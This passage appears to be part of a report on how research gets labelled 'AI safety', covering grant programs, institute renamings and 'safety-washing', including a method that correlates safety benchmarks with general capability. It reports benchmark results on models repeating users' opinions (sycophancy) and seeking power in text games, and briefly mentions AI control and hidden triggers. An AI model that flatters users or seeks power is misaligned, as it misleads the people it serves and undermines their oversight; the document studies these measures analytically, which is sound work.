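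The wording could also change while the research continued. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy gave UC Santa Cruz $265,000 over three years for Cihang Xie's research on adversarial robustness, again as a way to improve AI safety. Two years later it gave the same laboratory another $114,000. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* describes the new grant as support for research on "adversarial robustness in AI systems", without mentioning safety. Both grants belonged to the funder's program on potential risks from advanced AI. Nothing suggests that Xie had changed direction, and the most likely explanation is that someone wrote a shorter description.

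Unlike a reviewer's label on a finished paper, a funder's label can increase the amount of robustness research without altering its methods. The 2023 grant paid for two graduate students. If Open Philanthropy had not considered robustness relevant to AI risk, those students might have worked on something else or had no funding. The label also increases the amount of safety research only if Open Philanthropy was right that robustness research helps reduce AI risk.

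### A call that required the word

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, asked applicants to use the label themselves. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total.

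A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine learning component, such as a self-driving car or software that recommends medical treatment. NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES", the funding program's initials. Proposals also needed a section headed "Safety Plan" that gave the conditions under which the system would be safe and a technique for checking how safe it was. NSF returned proposals that lacked this section without reviewing them.

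Applicants could easily add a title and a heading to an existing project, but other rules were harder to meet just by rewording a proposal. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, not just for the component that learned. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy on standard tasks, a sensible guard against relabeling. Anyone asking for more than $800,000 also had to plan an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

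NSF defined safety broadly in its call, including robustness, reliability under uncertainty or human error, resistance to rare disasters, and safe behavior in unfamiliar settings. It also mentioned systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, a concern central to the narrow definition, in the same sentence as crashes and prediction errors. An engineer who verified aircraft software and a researcher worried about misaligned AI could both have proposed work that fit the call.

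NSF's safety program excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Open Philanthropy helped sponsor that program while also funding research on attacks, including Mądry's, as AI safety. The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because NSF may have wanted to leave attacks to its computer security programs. But they show that a grant's label depends partly on how a funder divides its budget.

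NSF announced the first 11 projects at a total cost of $10.9 million. Two of them concern generative AI or AI that produces sequences. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles, power grids or reinforcement learning. One, at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina, will build a system called "Data-enabled Simplex", named after an established control engineering design with a simple, trusted backup controller. In this program, "safety" often had the meaning control engineers already gave it.

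### From the call to the award

Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech won an NSF award that began in October 2024. Its public abstract, titled *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, is a good example of how a funder's language gets into a description of research.

The award abstract repeats a 31-word sentence from the call about why testing a model on a fixed set of examples gives limited assurance, changing only "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. The project's stated goal repeats the call's description of systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence", and its expected outcome repeats the call's passage about design principles that practitioners could use.

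Applicants have good reason to borrow NSF's phrases, because reviewers must decide whether a project fits the program and the phrases make the fit obvious. But the phrases are evidence of what NSF wanted, not of what the researchers would do. Someone who used a language model to sort these award abstracts would be classifying a good deal of NSF's own prose.

Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis planned to combine two ways of controlling a system, calculating actions from a model of it and learning actions from experience without one. They would use control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods. In their 2025 slides, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, they promised a way to monitor for unsafe behavior and a learning method guaranteed to settle on a solution within a set time.

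Another award abstract, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, states more plainly what the researchers want to prevent, which is collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. They plan to create a formal language for writing safety requirements that involve time and uncertainty, develop software that checks whether a neural network meets those requirements, and run tests on small autonomous racing cars. Even without the word "safety", a reader could tell from this abstract that the project was about preventing crashes.

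### From the award to the papers

Comparing a project's papers with what the same researchers published earlier is a better test of whether the work changed. Three of the NSF projects have published enough papers for this comparison. They are not a representative sample, and all three may still produce different work.

Malikopoulos had already been studying how to control a system when the available model of it is wrong, for instance when a computer simulation of a vehicle does not quite match the real one. In *Combining Learning and Control in Linear Systems* (2023), Malikopoulos proposed running the real system and the model side by side and adding a penalty for the difference between them. The paper credited two earlier NSF grants, and its abstract did not mention safety.

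Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, credits the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award alongside two other NSF grants and the software company MathWorks. It asks when the best control for the model is also the best one for the real system. The controller tries to minimize

∫₀ᵀ [ℓ(t, x, u) + β(t)‖x − x̂‖²] dt + φ(x(T))

Here x is the state of the model, x̂ is the measured state of the real system, and u is the control, such as how hard to press the accelerator. The running cost is ℓ, the cost of the final state is φ, and β sets the weight of the penalty for a mismatch. The penalty at any given moment does not contain u, so it affects which control is best at that moment only indirectly, by changing how the model's state is valued over time. Malikopoulos uses this to find conditions under which the same control is best for both the model and the real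 system, even though they behave differently.

The 2023 paper dealt with linear systems that move in discrete steps, and the 2026 paper covers a wider class of systems in continuous time. Malikopoulos also added a paragraph on methods for learning safely to the literature review. But the penalty and the underlying question are much the same, and the abstract still does not mention safety. The formula does not distinguish a dangerous outcome from an expensive one, since ℓ could stand for injuries or for fuel.

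The word first appeared with the award and is absent from this paper's abstract, so the label here changed only the name of the research, or little more. Malikopoulos is candid in presenting the paper as work on optimal control. One paper with four sponsors cannot show what the whole project achieved, especially as the award runs until September 2027 and has a second investigator.

The University of Wisconsin project started from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means spotting unfamiliar inputs. Sharon Li, who leads the project and publishes as Yixuan Li, had worked on this before. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, used constrained optimization to learn from the data a model receives after release, an unlabeled mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

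The method tells the detector to accept as little of the mixture as possible while still accepting nearly all the examples known to be familiar. Suppose a fifth of the mixture is unfamiliar and the detector must accept 95 percent of familiar inputs. If it accepts a share *a* of the unfamiliar ones, it accepts this share of the mixture:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2*a* = 0.76 + 0.2*a*

A detector that accepts 96 percent of the mixture must be accepting every unfamiliar input, while one that accepts 78 percent must be accepting only a tenth of them. The researchers can therefore reduce how often the detector accepts unfamiliar inputs without having any labeled examples of them. A further constraint keeps the model accurate at its original task.

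In safe reinforcement learning, the constraint usually limits harm. Katz-Samuels and colleagues reverse this arrangement by having the detector minimize missed warnings while the constraints protect ordinary performance. Both methods use Lagrange multipliers, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues presented theirs as a contribution to detection. The word "safely" appears in the first sentence of their introduction but not in the abstract.

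*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which also has Li as an author, mentions safety earlier than the 2022 paper did, referring to "safety and reliability" in the first sentence of the abstract. It uses the same formula for the mixture and the same measure of success, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. On a standard collection of small photographs, this share was 7.80 percent with the 2022 method and 1.88 percent with the new one.

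That is a real improvement, and the method is new. It picks out likely unfamiliar inputs by how much each would change the model's parameters during training, then trains a detector on them. Du and colleagues also prove limits on how often the method makes mistakes. But a researcher with no interest in safety could have had good reason to do the same work.

The grant may not explain the new wording either. The paper appeared in February 2024, and at least one of the first awards in the program began only in December 2023. Li's group had therefore probably finished much of the research before any of the money arrived. Applying for the grant in the spring of 2023 may have encouraged the group to emphasize safety, or the group may have been following a trend in the field.

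By 2025 the work itself also showed signs of change. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of award holders, still begins with unfamiliar data. One slide shows a driving model that mistakes an unknown object for a billboard with 95 percent confidence and treats the way ahead as safe. But the project now also covers models that keep adapting after release and large models that handle both images and text, and studying these requires new experiments. Much of machine learning was moving to the same models at the time, so the safety program does not fully explain the change.

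The project at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State has the strongest case that its work involves physical danger. In *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define "policy safety" as a constrained reinforcement learning problem that accounts for risk. They object that standard methods consider only an average, which is too little information for safe decisions. Their algorithm estimates the whole range of possible results and can give the bad ones extra weight. For the delivery robot that drives fast in one run out of three, the average cost is 2, but the average over the worst third of runs is 4. If the owner limited the worst-third average, that could rule out this mix of runs even though it meets the limit on the overall average.

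The researchers tested this algorithm on two standard toy problems, walking near a cliff and balancing a pole. Engineers on the project also built a drone with folding arms that can squeeze through gaps and survive contact with walls. The three papers listed as the project's products are all about such drones, and none has "safe" in its title. The researchers had not yet combined the drone with the learning algorithm, but planned to do so next. If they do, the program will have helped a single project connect theory with a machine that can crash. NSF's preference for tests on real systems may be one reason they planned this step.

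### Money as a reason to change names

Researchers in other fields have also changed labels when funders offered money. The number of nanotechnology journals grew rapidly, which measures how far the name spread but not how many laboratories changed their experiments. Measuring that would require comparing hundreds of laboratories before and after, as with the three projects above.

Something similar may have happened inside AI safety with the label "mechanistic interpretability". Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing were frustrated with newcomers who used the label and kept rediscovering existing methods. Some of the established researchers adopted it anyway. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the label's appeal: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

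The joke is anecdotal, and it comes from two researchers with a stake in the older field. But it describes a more ordinary process than deception. A professor who has studied the internals of language models for years meets students who want to work on mechanistic interpretability and grantmakers who want to pay for it. Adopting the new name takes little effort, and the name may even be accurate.

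### What funder credits can show

Acknowledgments show which funders researchers chose to name. In the safety papers that the tracker found at three machine learning conferences, Open Philanthropy is named far more often than any other philanthropic funder. It appears in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute.

Even so, 120 is only about 5 percent of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. A funder could provide a large share of one kind of funding and still have only a modest influence on the field as a whole. The comparison does not measure how often NSF or other government agencies paid for the research, and the search could miss credits deep in an appendix.

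The count also starts from papers already classified as safety, so it can overlook the grants that matter most for relabeling. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, acknowledges funding from both Open Philanthropy and NSF. A narrow definition of safety would probably place this benchmark under reliability, and the total would then leave out Open Philanthropy's support for it. The tracker can be used to count the safety papers Open Philanthropy supported, but not to measure how much robustness research the funder paid for in the name of safety.

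A funding credit is also weak evidence of a paper's purpose, because funders can support work outside their own fields. Contributors to the benchmark, which concerns distribution shift, had fellowships or other support from Google, an investment company, Japanese foundations and the US military, among others.

Coefficient Giving now gives much more money than it did at the time of those early robustness grants. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, reports that the funder has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups "navigating transformative AI". It had listed its adversarial robustness grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The newer phrase is broader because it can cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Transformer adds that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which leaves most organizations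 in the field dependent on donors like Coefficient Giving. An applicant rejected by such a donor may not find another that uses the same terms.

### Britain's fund for alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, leads a fund called the Alignment Project, which uses a narrower label than NSF did. The fund started in 2025 and offers up to £1 million per project. In its first round, it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

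The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to address one of two challenges. The first is to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to, which researchers call AI control. The second is to design systems that don't try to. An engineer with a better detector for unfamiliar images could have answered NSF's call almost directly, but to qualify here they would have to explain how the detector helps when the AI system itself is the source of the danger.

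That condition makes it harder, but not impossible, to qualify by only renaming existing work. The fund invites researchers from across disciplines, and a mathematician or economist can often connect an existing theorem to misaligned AI in a paragraph. The fund may want exactly this, since an old idea from another field can still be useful. The label fits only if the research goes on to use the connection. A proof about bargaining does this if the researcher changes its assumptions to fit AI systems and finds that the result changes too.

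The label also has to suit many sponsors. The Alignment Project has backing from government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, from philanthropies, and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. At the launch, the UK government described alignment as a way to overcome the lack of trust that holds back AI adoption and to keep Britain competitive. In the same announcement, it spoke of helping "AI safety" keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A minister interested in economic growth and a scientist afraid of losing control of AI could therefore support the same grants for different reasons.

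### What "safe" means in two American texts

When governments write rules rather than funding calls, the meaning of "AI safety" they choose determines who has to do what. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047, which differ in both the harms and the circumstances they cover. Neither became binding law, since the Blueprint was only guidance and California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

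| | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Unintended harm, including discrimination and bias | Mass casualties or very large financial damage |
| Circumstances | Normal use of the system | Includes deliberate misuse outside normal use |
| Source of the idea | Conventional safety science, which keeps risk within an acceptable level | Fear of existential risk, going back to early cybernetics |
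| Systems | Automated systems that affect people's lives | Certain AI models |

The Blueprint and SB 1047 also differ in the circumstances they address. Under the Blueprint, engineers look for harms that arise when people use a system as intended, and try to reduce that risk through independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047 was partly a response to people who would use a model in ways its developer never intended. A lending model that rejects too many applicants from one group who would have repaid their loans would be unsafe under the Blueprint even if nobody misused it, but SB 1047 would not have covered it. A model that behaves well for ordinary customers but could help a determined attacker cause mass deaths might do well under the Blueprint and badly under SB 1047.

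The texts also imply different kinds of research. The Blueprint's meaning of safety calls for audits of how a system treats people in a particular setting, while SB 1047's calls for tests of what a model could do if misused. A government that promised to fund "AI safety research" without choosing between these meanings would leave the choice to whoever reviewed the proposals.

Vice President Kamala Harris contested this division at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Wang recounts that Harris asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs does not face something existential "for her". Harris used the vocabulary of extinction to claim attention for a harm to one person. This relabeling runs in the opposite direction from most of the grants, because she applied the field's most dramatic word to a problem that already had a name.

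Wang also describes how national security can bring the different meanings together. US export controls on chips are mostly about competition with China. They also became a safety measure, without having to change, once people began to describe them as a way to limit the spread of powerful AI systems. Wang objects that this description hides a trade-off, because an escalating rivalry between the two countries could raise existential risk as easily as reduce it.

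### New names for the institutes

In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An organization might change its name because its work has changed, or so that it can continue the same work under a government with different priorities.

Britain's institute kept its initials and much of its vocabulary when its name changed. UK AISI's *Grants* carries the notice "We are now the AI Security Institute" and then invites work on "AI security and safety". The renamed institute supports the Alignment Project, which sets challenges that researchers worried about loss of control had been working on for years. The phrase "collective security" lets this work fit under the new name. The records show that funding for alignment continued after the name changed.

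The new name fits other subjects less well. An AI system that tries to escape human control or helps with cyberattacks is plainly a security problem, but a lending model with unequal error rates is not one in the ordinary sense. It also does not fit either of the Alignment Project's two challenges. A fairness researcher who could have argued under the old name that discrimination makes a system unsafe would now have to argue that it threatens security, which is harder. The change could therefore discourage some applications even if officials never turned one down.

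The American name drops both words. "Standards" could cover work on almost any aspect of AI, and "innovation" suggests helping companies as much as checking them. Yet Transformer identified Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as the center's head of safety after the renaming. His title is modest evidence that safety work continued, but it does not show how many people do that work or what they are allowed to publish. Lists of an institute's staff, budget and the tests it runs would be much better evidence of what changed than its name.

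News organizations reported in 2025 that US officials had told research partners to drop terms about safety and fairness from an agreement, and that agencies had cancelled or reworded grants over flagged words. Cancelling a grant stops the research it paid for. Deleting a term from an agreement may not change the research at all, or researchers may take it as a sign that some of their work is no longer welcome.

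The effect of rewording a grant depends on which words are removed. The abstract for the project on preventing collisions, for example, includes a promise to give priority to students from underrepresented minority groups. Removing that promise could deprive those students of an opportunity, but it would not change the verification software. Another project in the program, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, lists the prevention of bias and discrimination among its aims. If its researchers had to delete that phrase, they could keep testing for discrimination under another name, or they could conclude that the funder doesn't want this work and stop.

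## Safety-washing and how to test for it

Critics use the term "safety-washing" for presenting work, products or capability gains as safety progress when they are not. People have a reason to do this when funders, governments and customers value the word "safety". The accusation is usually hard to check, but researchers have found a way to test one version of it quantitatively.

### Three complaints with one name

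"Safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for companies misleadingly presenting themselves or their products as good for the environment. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on LessWrong, proposed using the word for AI and began with an example of greenwashing. The oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. It spends little on the preserve but many millions on television advertisements about it.

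Scholl's other, milder example was hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guessed that the signs do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up are sincere. So greenwashing need not involve a lie, and it can even have some benefit. For AI, Scholl pointed to a new company that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. As Scholl understood the argument, the company would collect a lot of feedback about what people want, which would help with alignment.

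The following month, an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) described a social reason for the confusion. It described an imaginary world where oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. According to the episode, AI was already like this because people drew no clear line between making AI more powerful and making it safe.

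The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because anyone with the right instruments can measure an oil company's emissions, while researchers disagree about what makes an AI system safe. Someone who makes chatbots less hateful may sincerely consider this safety research, while a critic who worries only about extinction may call it safety-washing. The critic is then doing boundary-work too, by trying to define what counts as safety research.

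"Safety-washing" covers three complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence. One is that a company overstates how much it cares about safety. An outsider would check this by comparing the company's statements with its budgets, staffing and release decisions.

Another complaint is that researchers relabel work as safety research when it mainly makes models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title as Scholl's post, describes two ways this happens. Papers by well-known safety researchers tend to count as safety research by default, even if the same paper by other people would look like ordinary capability research. Researchers may also describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. As with the NSF projects, the best evidence comes from comparing earlier and later experiments.

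The remaining complaint is that safety benchmarks can make ordinary progress look like safety progress. This happens when a developer can raise its score just by training a larger model, even if everyone involved is honest.

Scholl's post led to an argument about how to deal with renamed research. Dan Hendrycks replied that the X-Risk Sheet, a form on which researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk, exists because of this problem. Another commenter feared that the sheets would mostly increase safety-washing, because authors can somehow connect almost any AI paper to existential risk. This commenter had spent about two years building a forecasting platform for questions about AI, then stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. The completed sheet from 2022 was also about forecasting.

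### What companies write about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how three companies that offer general-purpose chatbots write about safety. It analyzes 75 public documents using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading used to identify how language gives some people authority over others.

The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable for a failure. They presented governance as internal committees and selective calls for regulation. They described risk as broad and urgent, requiring constant monitoring, red-teaming and gradual deployment. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes companies look like active stewards of AI while limiting outside oversight. They warn other researchers in human-computer interaction against adopting the companies' terms uncritically.

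The finding about accountability is the most useful for testing a company's claims, because a reader can check whether a document names anyone who must answer for a failure. The other findings are harder to interpret, because a sincere company would also write about monitoring and red-teaming. De and colleagues also define safety to include inclusion, equitable access, transparency and accountability, so a document that treats safety as a technical subject will fall short of their standard even if the company is sincere. Their study shows how companies use the word "safety". Evidence that a company overstates its care would have to include what it did, such as how often a bad test result delayed a release.

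Ren and colleagues give a more specific example from BBQ, the benchmark for stereotypes. In some BBQ questions, the text does not contain the answer, and a model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype. In others, the text gives the answer, so the question mostly tests reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included the comprehension questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure for its Gemma models. The engineers may have used a standard list of tests, but a reader could easily think a model had become less prejudiced when it had only become better at reading.

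### How to compare safety with capability

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wanted to find out which safety benchmarks have this problem. Their method requires a single number for each model's general capability. In the preprint, they gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. They put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

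They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capabilities score is its value on that sum:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The resulting scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for a large model from Mistral.

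The capabilities score, a weighted sum of results on 12 tests, can stand for all of them because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. The average correlation between two of the tests was 0.675. If every pair had this correlation, the score would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 of the variation, or 70 percent. The actual figure was 70.8 percent. The score also closely tracks the computing power that developers used for training.

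The last step is to compare the models' capabilities scores with their safety benchmark scores, adjusted where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Suppose five models are ranked from 1 to 5 on both scales, with 5 the highest.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
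|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety benchmark X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Safety benchmark Y | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

On benchmark X, only models D and E change places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On benchmark Y, the differences are 4, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their squares add up to 36, and the correlation is 1 − 216/120, or −0.8.

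A company that trained a more capable model could expect a better score on X without doing any safety work. It could expect a worse score on Y, so an improvement on Y would be more impressive.

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low and, for comparison, cite one of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Their cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. If the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. But eight of the 26 are different sizes of a single model, Qwen1.5, so they are not independent. A gap as large as the one between benchmarks X and Y is still informative, but a benchmark at 0.35 may be no different from one at 0.45.

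### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The table gives results for chat models from the preprint and the version that Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that another model grades | 0.79 | Not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | Competes for people's votes | 0.62 | Not reported |
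| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 | Not reported |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | Used to measure capability |
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral situations | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and rewording | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.18 |
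| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Avoids seeking power in text games | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Avoids repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.73 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.87 |

Scores on benchmarks for human preferences and scalable oversight mostly rose with capability. People prefer a model that writes better code, so a model can win votes in Chatbot Arena just by being more capable. Researchers used GPQA and QuALITY in scalable oversight experiments because the answers are hard for people to check, but a model's own score on them mostly measures how well it answers hard questions.

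Bias and resistance to jailbreaks were largely separable from capability. For jailbreak resistance, the preprint gives correlations with capability between −0.28 and −0.43, depending on the attack. AdvGLUE also tests robustness to attacks but had a correlation of 0.66, so a general argument that "robustness" does or does not depend on capability would be wrong about some of these tests. Ren and colleagues list many such arguments, for and against several areas of safety research, and conclude that they predict the correlations poorly.

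The result for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, depended on the formula used to measure it. Researchers often use the Brier score, which for a single answer can be the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another model is always 100 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. It is overconfident but gets a better score, 0.10, because it makes fewer mistakes.

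In the preprint, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 among chat models, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is therefore misleading for ranking different models on safety, but it can still be useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since that model's accuracy may stay the same.

Ren and colleagues also say that WMDP is not prone to safety-washing, because its correlation with capability is strongly negative. They are right that a company cannot improve its score by making a model more capable. But a correlation of −0.88 means that capability predicts the score about as well as it predicts the score on ETHICS. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so a model with no knowledge does well on it, and a company with a weak model could advertise that result as safety. The benchmark is much more informative when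 researchers compare one model before and after trying to remove dangerous knowledge, and check that its other abilities remain.

### Differences between the two versions

The published version used 22 chat models, down from 26 in the preprint, and 14 capability tests, up from 12. One of the added tests was GPQA, which the preprint had treated as a safety benchmark. Reclassifying GPQA is consistent with the preprint's finding that it mostly measures capability.

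The most serious difference is in the MACHIAVELLI results. The correlations for seeking power, reducing others' utility and breaking ethical rules were −0.46, −0.50 and −0.53 in the preprint, but 0.46, 0.48 and 0.55 in the published version. Both versions say that a positive number means more capable models are safer, so they support opposite conclusions about whether power-seeking in these games gets worse as models improve. The sizes are so similar that someone probably reversed the scale in one version. Neither version explains the change, and readers should not rely on either conclusion without checking the data.

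The correlation for the ambiguous BBQ questions also changed sign, from −0.37 to 0.29. Both values fall within Ren and colleagues' range for a low correlation, so their conclusion about bias does not change. The preprint's appendix gives the same figure, −37.3 percent, for another bias benchmark, which may be a copying error.

The published version also makes a milder argument. The preprint described how companies and researchers engage in safety-washing. It also called alignment theory, by which it meant abstract arguments about what deep learning models will do, a counterproductive guide to research. The published version keeps the title but leaves out these passages. It mainly advises researchers on which problems to choose, and adds a defense of measuring problems that more capable models will solve.

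### What a correlation across past models can show

A correlation across models depends on which models are included and how developers happened to train them. For example, in the preprint, Ren and colleagues tested 63 image classifiers that developers had trained to resist attacks of various strengths. The test attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary images tended to do worse under attack, with a correlation of −0.42. For the published version, they included only classifiers trained against changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255, and among these, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose together.

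The two results are compatible. Training against very weak attacks barely reduces a classifier's ordinary accuracy but doesn't protect it against strong attacks. Including such classifiers produces a negative correlation, and excluding them can produce a positive one. Someone who saw only one result might draw the wrong conclusion about whether robustness is separate from capability.

Further training also changed how one benchmark correlated with capability in language models. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. In the published version, the correlation was −0.25 for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 0.55 for chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

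A correlation between capability and safety scores does not show that capability makes models safer. Developers with more money may train more capable models and pay for more safety work. Safety scores would then rise with capability even if capability alone did not make models safer. Comparing different sizes of one model, trained in the same way, would give better evidence.

Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the correlations depend on the models and on the tests used to define capability, and they analyze base and chat models separately for this reason. When they examined different kinds of capability, AdvGLUE had a correlation of 0.71 with tests of knowledge but only 0.37 with tests of mathematics, so it would count as separable if "capability" meant mathematics. They also found that removing one capability test at a time mostly had small effects on the models' capabilities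 scores. This supports the capabilities score, but it does not show how much the correlations with safety benchmarks would have changed.

Their preprint recommends recalculating the correlations as developers adopt new training methods, because the correlations can change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the preprint, notes that TruthfulQA scores had seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models. The post predicts that sycophancy, now separable from capabilities, will also become more closely related to scale. Sycophancy benchmarks would then measure capability.

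The figures in the table come from open models released by the spring of 2024. For the published version, Ren and colleagues also tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and found that a smaller model sometimes did better than a larger one on particular safety benchmarks, but two models are too few to update the correlations. Training methods have changed a great deal since then, so the 2024 figures can't be taken as facts about systems released in 2026.

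### A high correlation can hide a small difference

Rank correlation also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, score 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.3 and 90.4 on a safety benchmark. The rank correlation between capability and score is 1, but no company would get much publicity out of a gain of 0.4 points. If the scores were 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, the correlation would be the same, but the opportunity for safety-washing would be much larger.

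According to the preprint, a benchmark is therefore most open to safety-washing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a steep slope, meaning scores rise a lot as capability rises. The slope on TruthfulQA was 38.2 for chat models and 30.8 for base models. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, a moral benchmark, barely differed between models. MoralChoice, another moral benchmark, had a correlation of 0.47 even though most models scored around 100 percent.

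A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that the preprint's methods section never defined the slope. The commenter added that once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary, which would be clearer to report directly. This relationship is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation. Readers need both the correlation and the variation to judge whether a safety claim could be inflated, but the results tables in both versions of the paper give only the correlation.

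### If better models will solve the problem

The most basic objection is that a problem can be dangerous even if scale will eventually solve it. A medical chatbot that repeats a common misconception can injure a patient now, so a hospital choosing between two chatbots has good reason to look at their TruthfulQA scores.

Ren and colleagues reply that they are asking where researchers should spend their time. If a safety score rises with capability, they consider this good news because companies will improve it anyway as they make better products. Safety researchers can then work on problems that would otherwise remain, such as jailbreaks. The published version adds that measuring problems that scale will solve is still valuable, that some of these problems will shrink without disappearing, and that tests for dangerous capabilities can help people predict future risks. *The Bitter Lesson for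 AI Safety Research* also says that the criticism does not apply to diagnostic benchmarks, which researchers use to check whether a model has reached a threshold, without trying to improve the score.

This is a reasonable answer for a researcher choosing a project, as long as progress comes soon enough. It is less helpful for deciding whether a company has misled anyone. A company that reports "our new model repeats fewer misconceptions" may be truthfully describing a real benefit. It would mislead people if it suggested that the improvement came from special safety work, or that the model was safer overall. Ren and colleagues similarly note that more capable models are more truthful but also know more about weapons.

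They advise researchers to invent training methods that make safety improve along with capability, and they cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as a success because it made toxicity fall as models grew. But after such a success, the toxicity benchmark would correlate highly with capability and look like a candidate for safety-washing. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the benchmark only ever measured capability or that earlier safety research worked. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare models trained with and without the safety method.

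The test also leaves out much safety research. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or hidden triggers in models, because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Transparency is closely related to interpretability, the largest subject in Silva and Oduro's count, so people still have to read an interpretability paper to judge whether it is renamed capability research.

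### What 210 benchmarks measure

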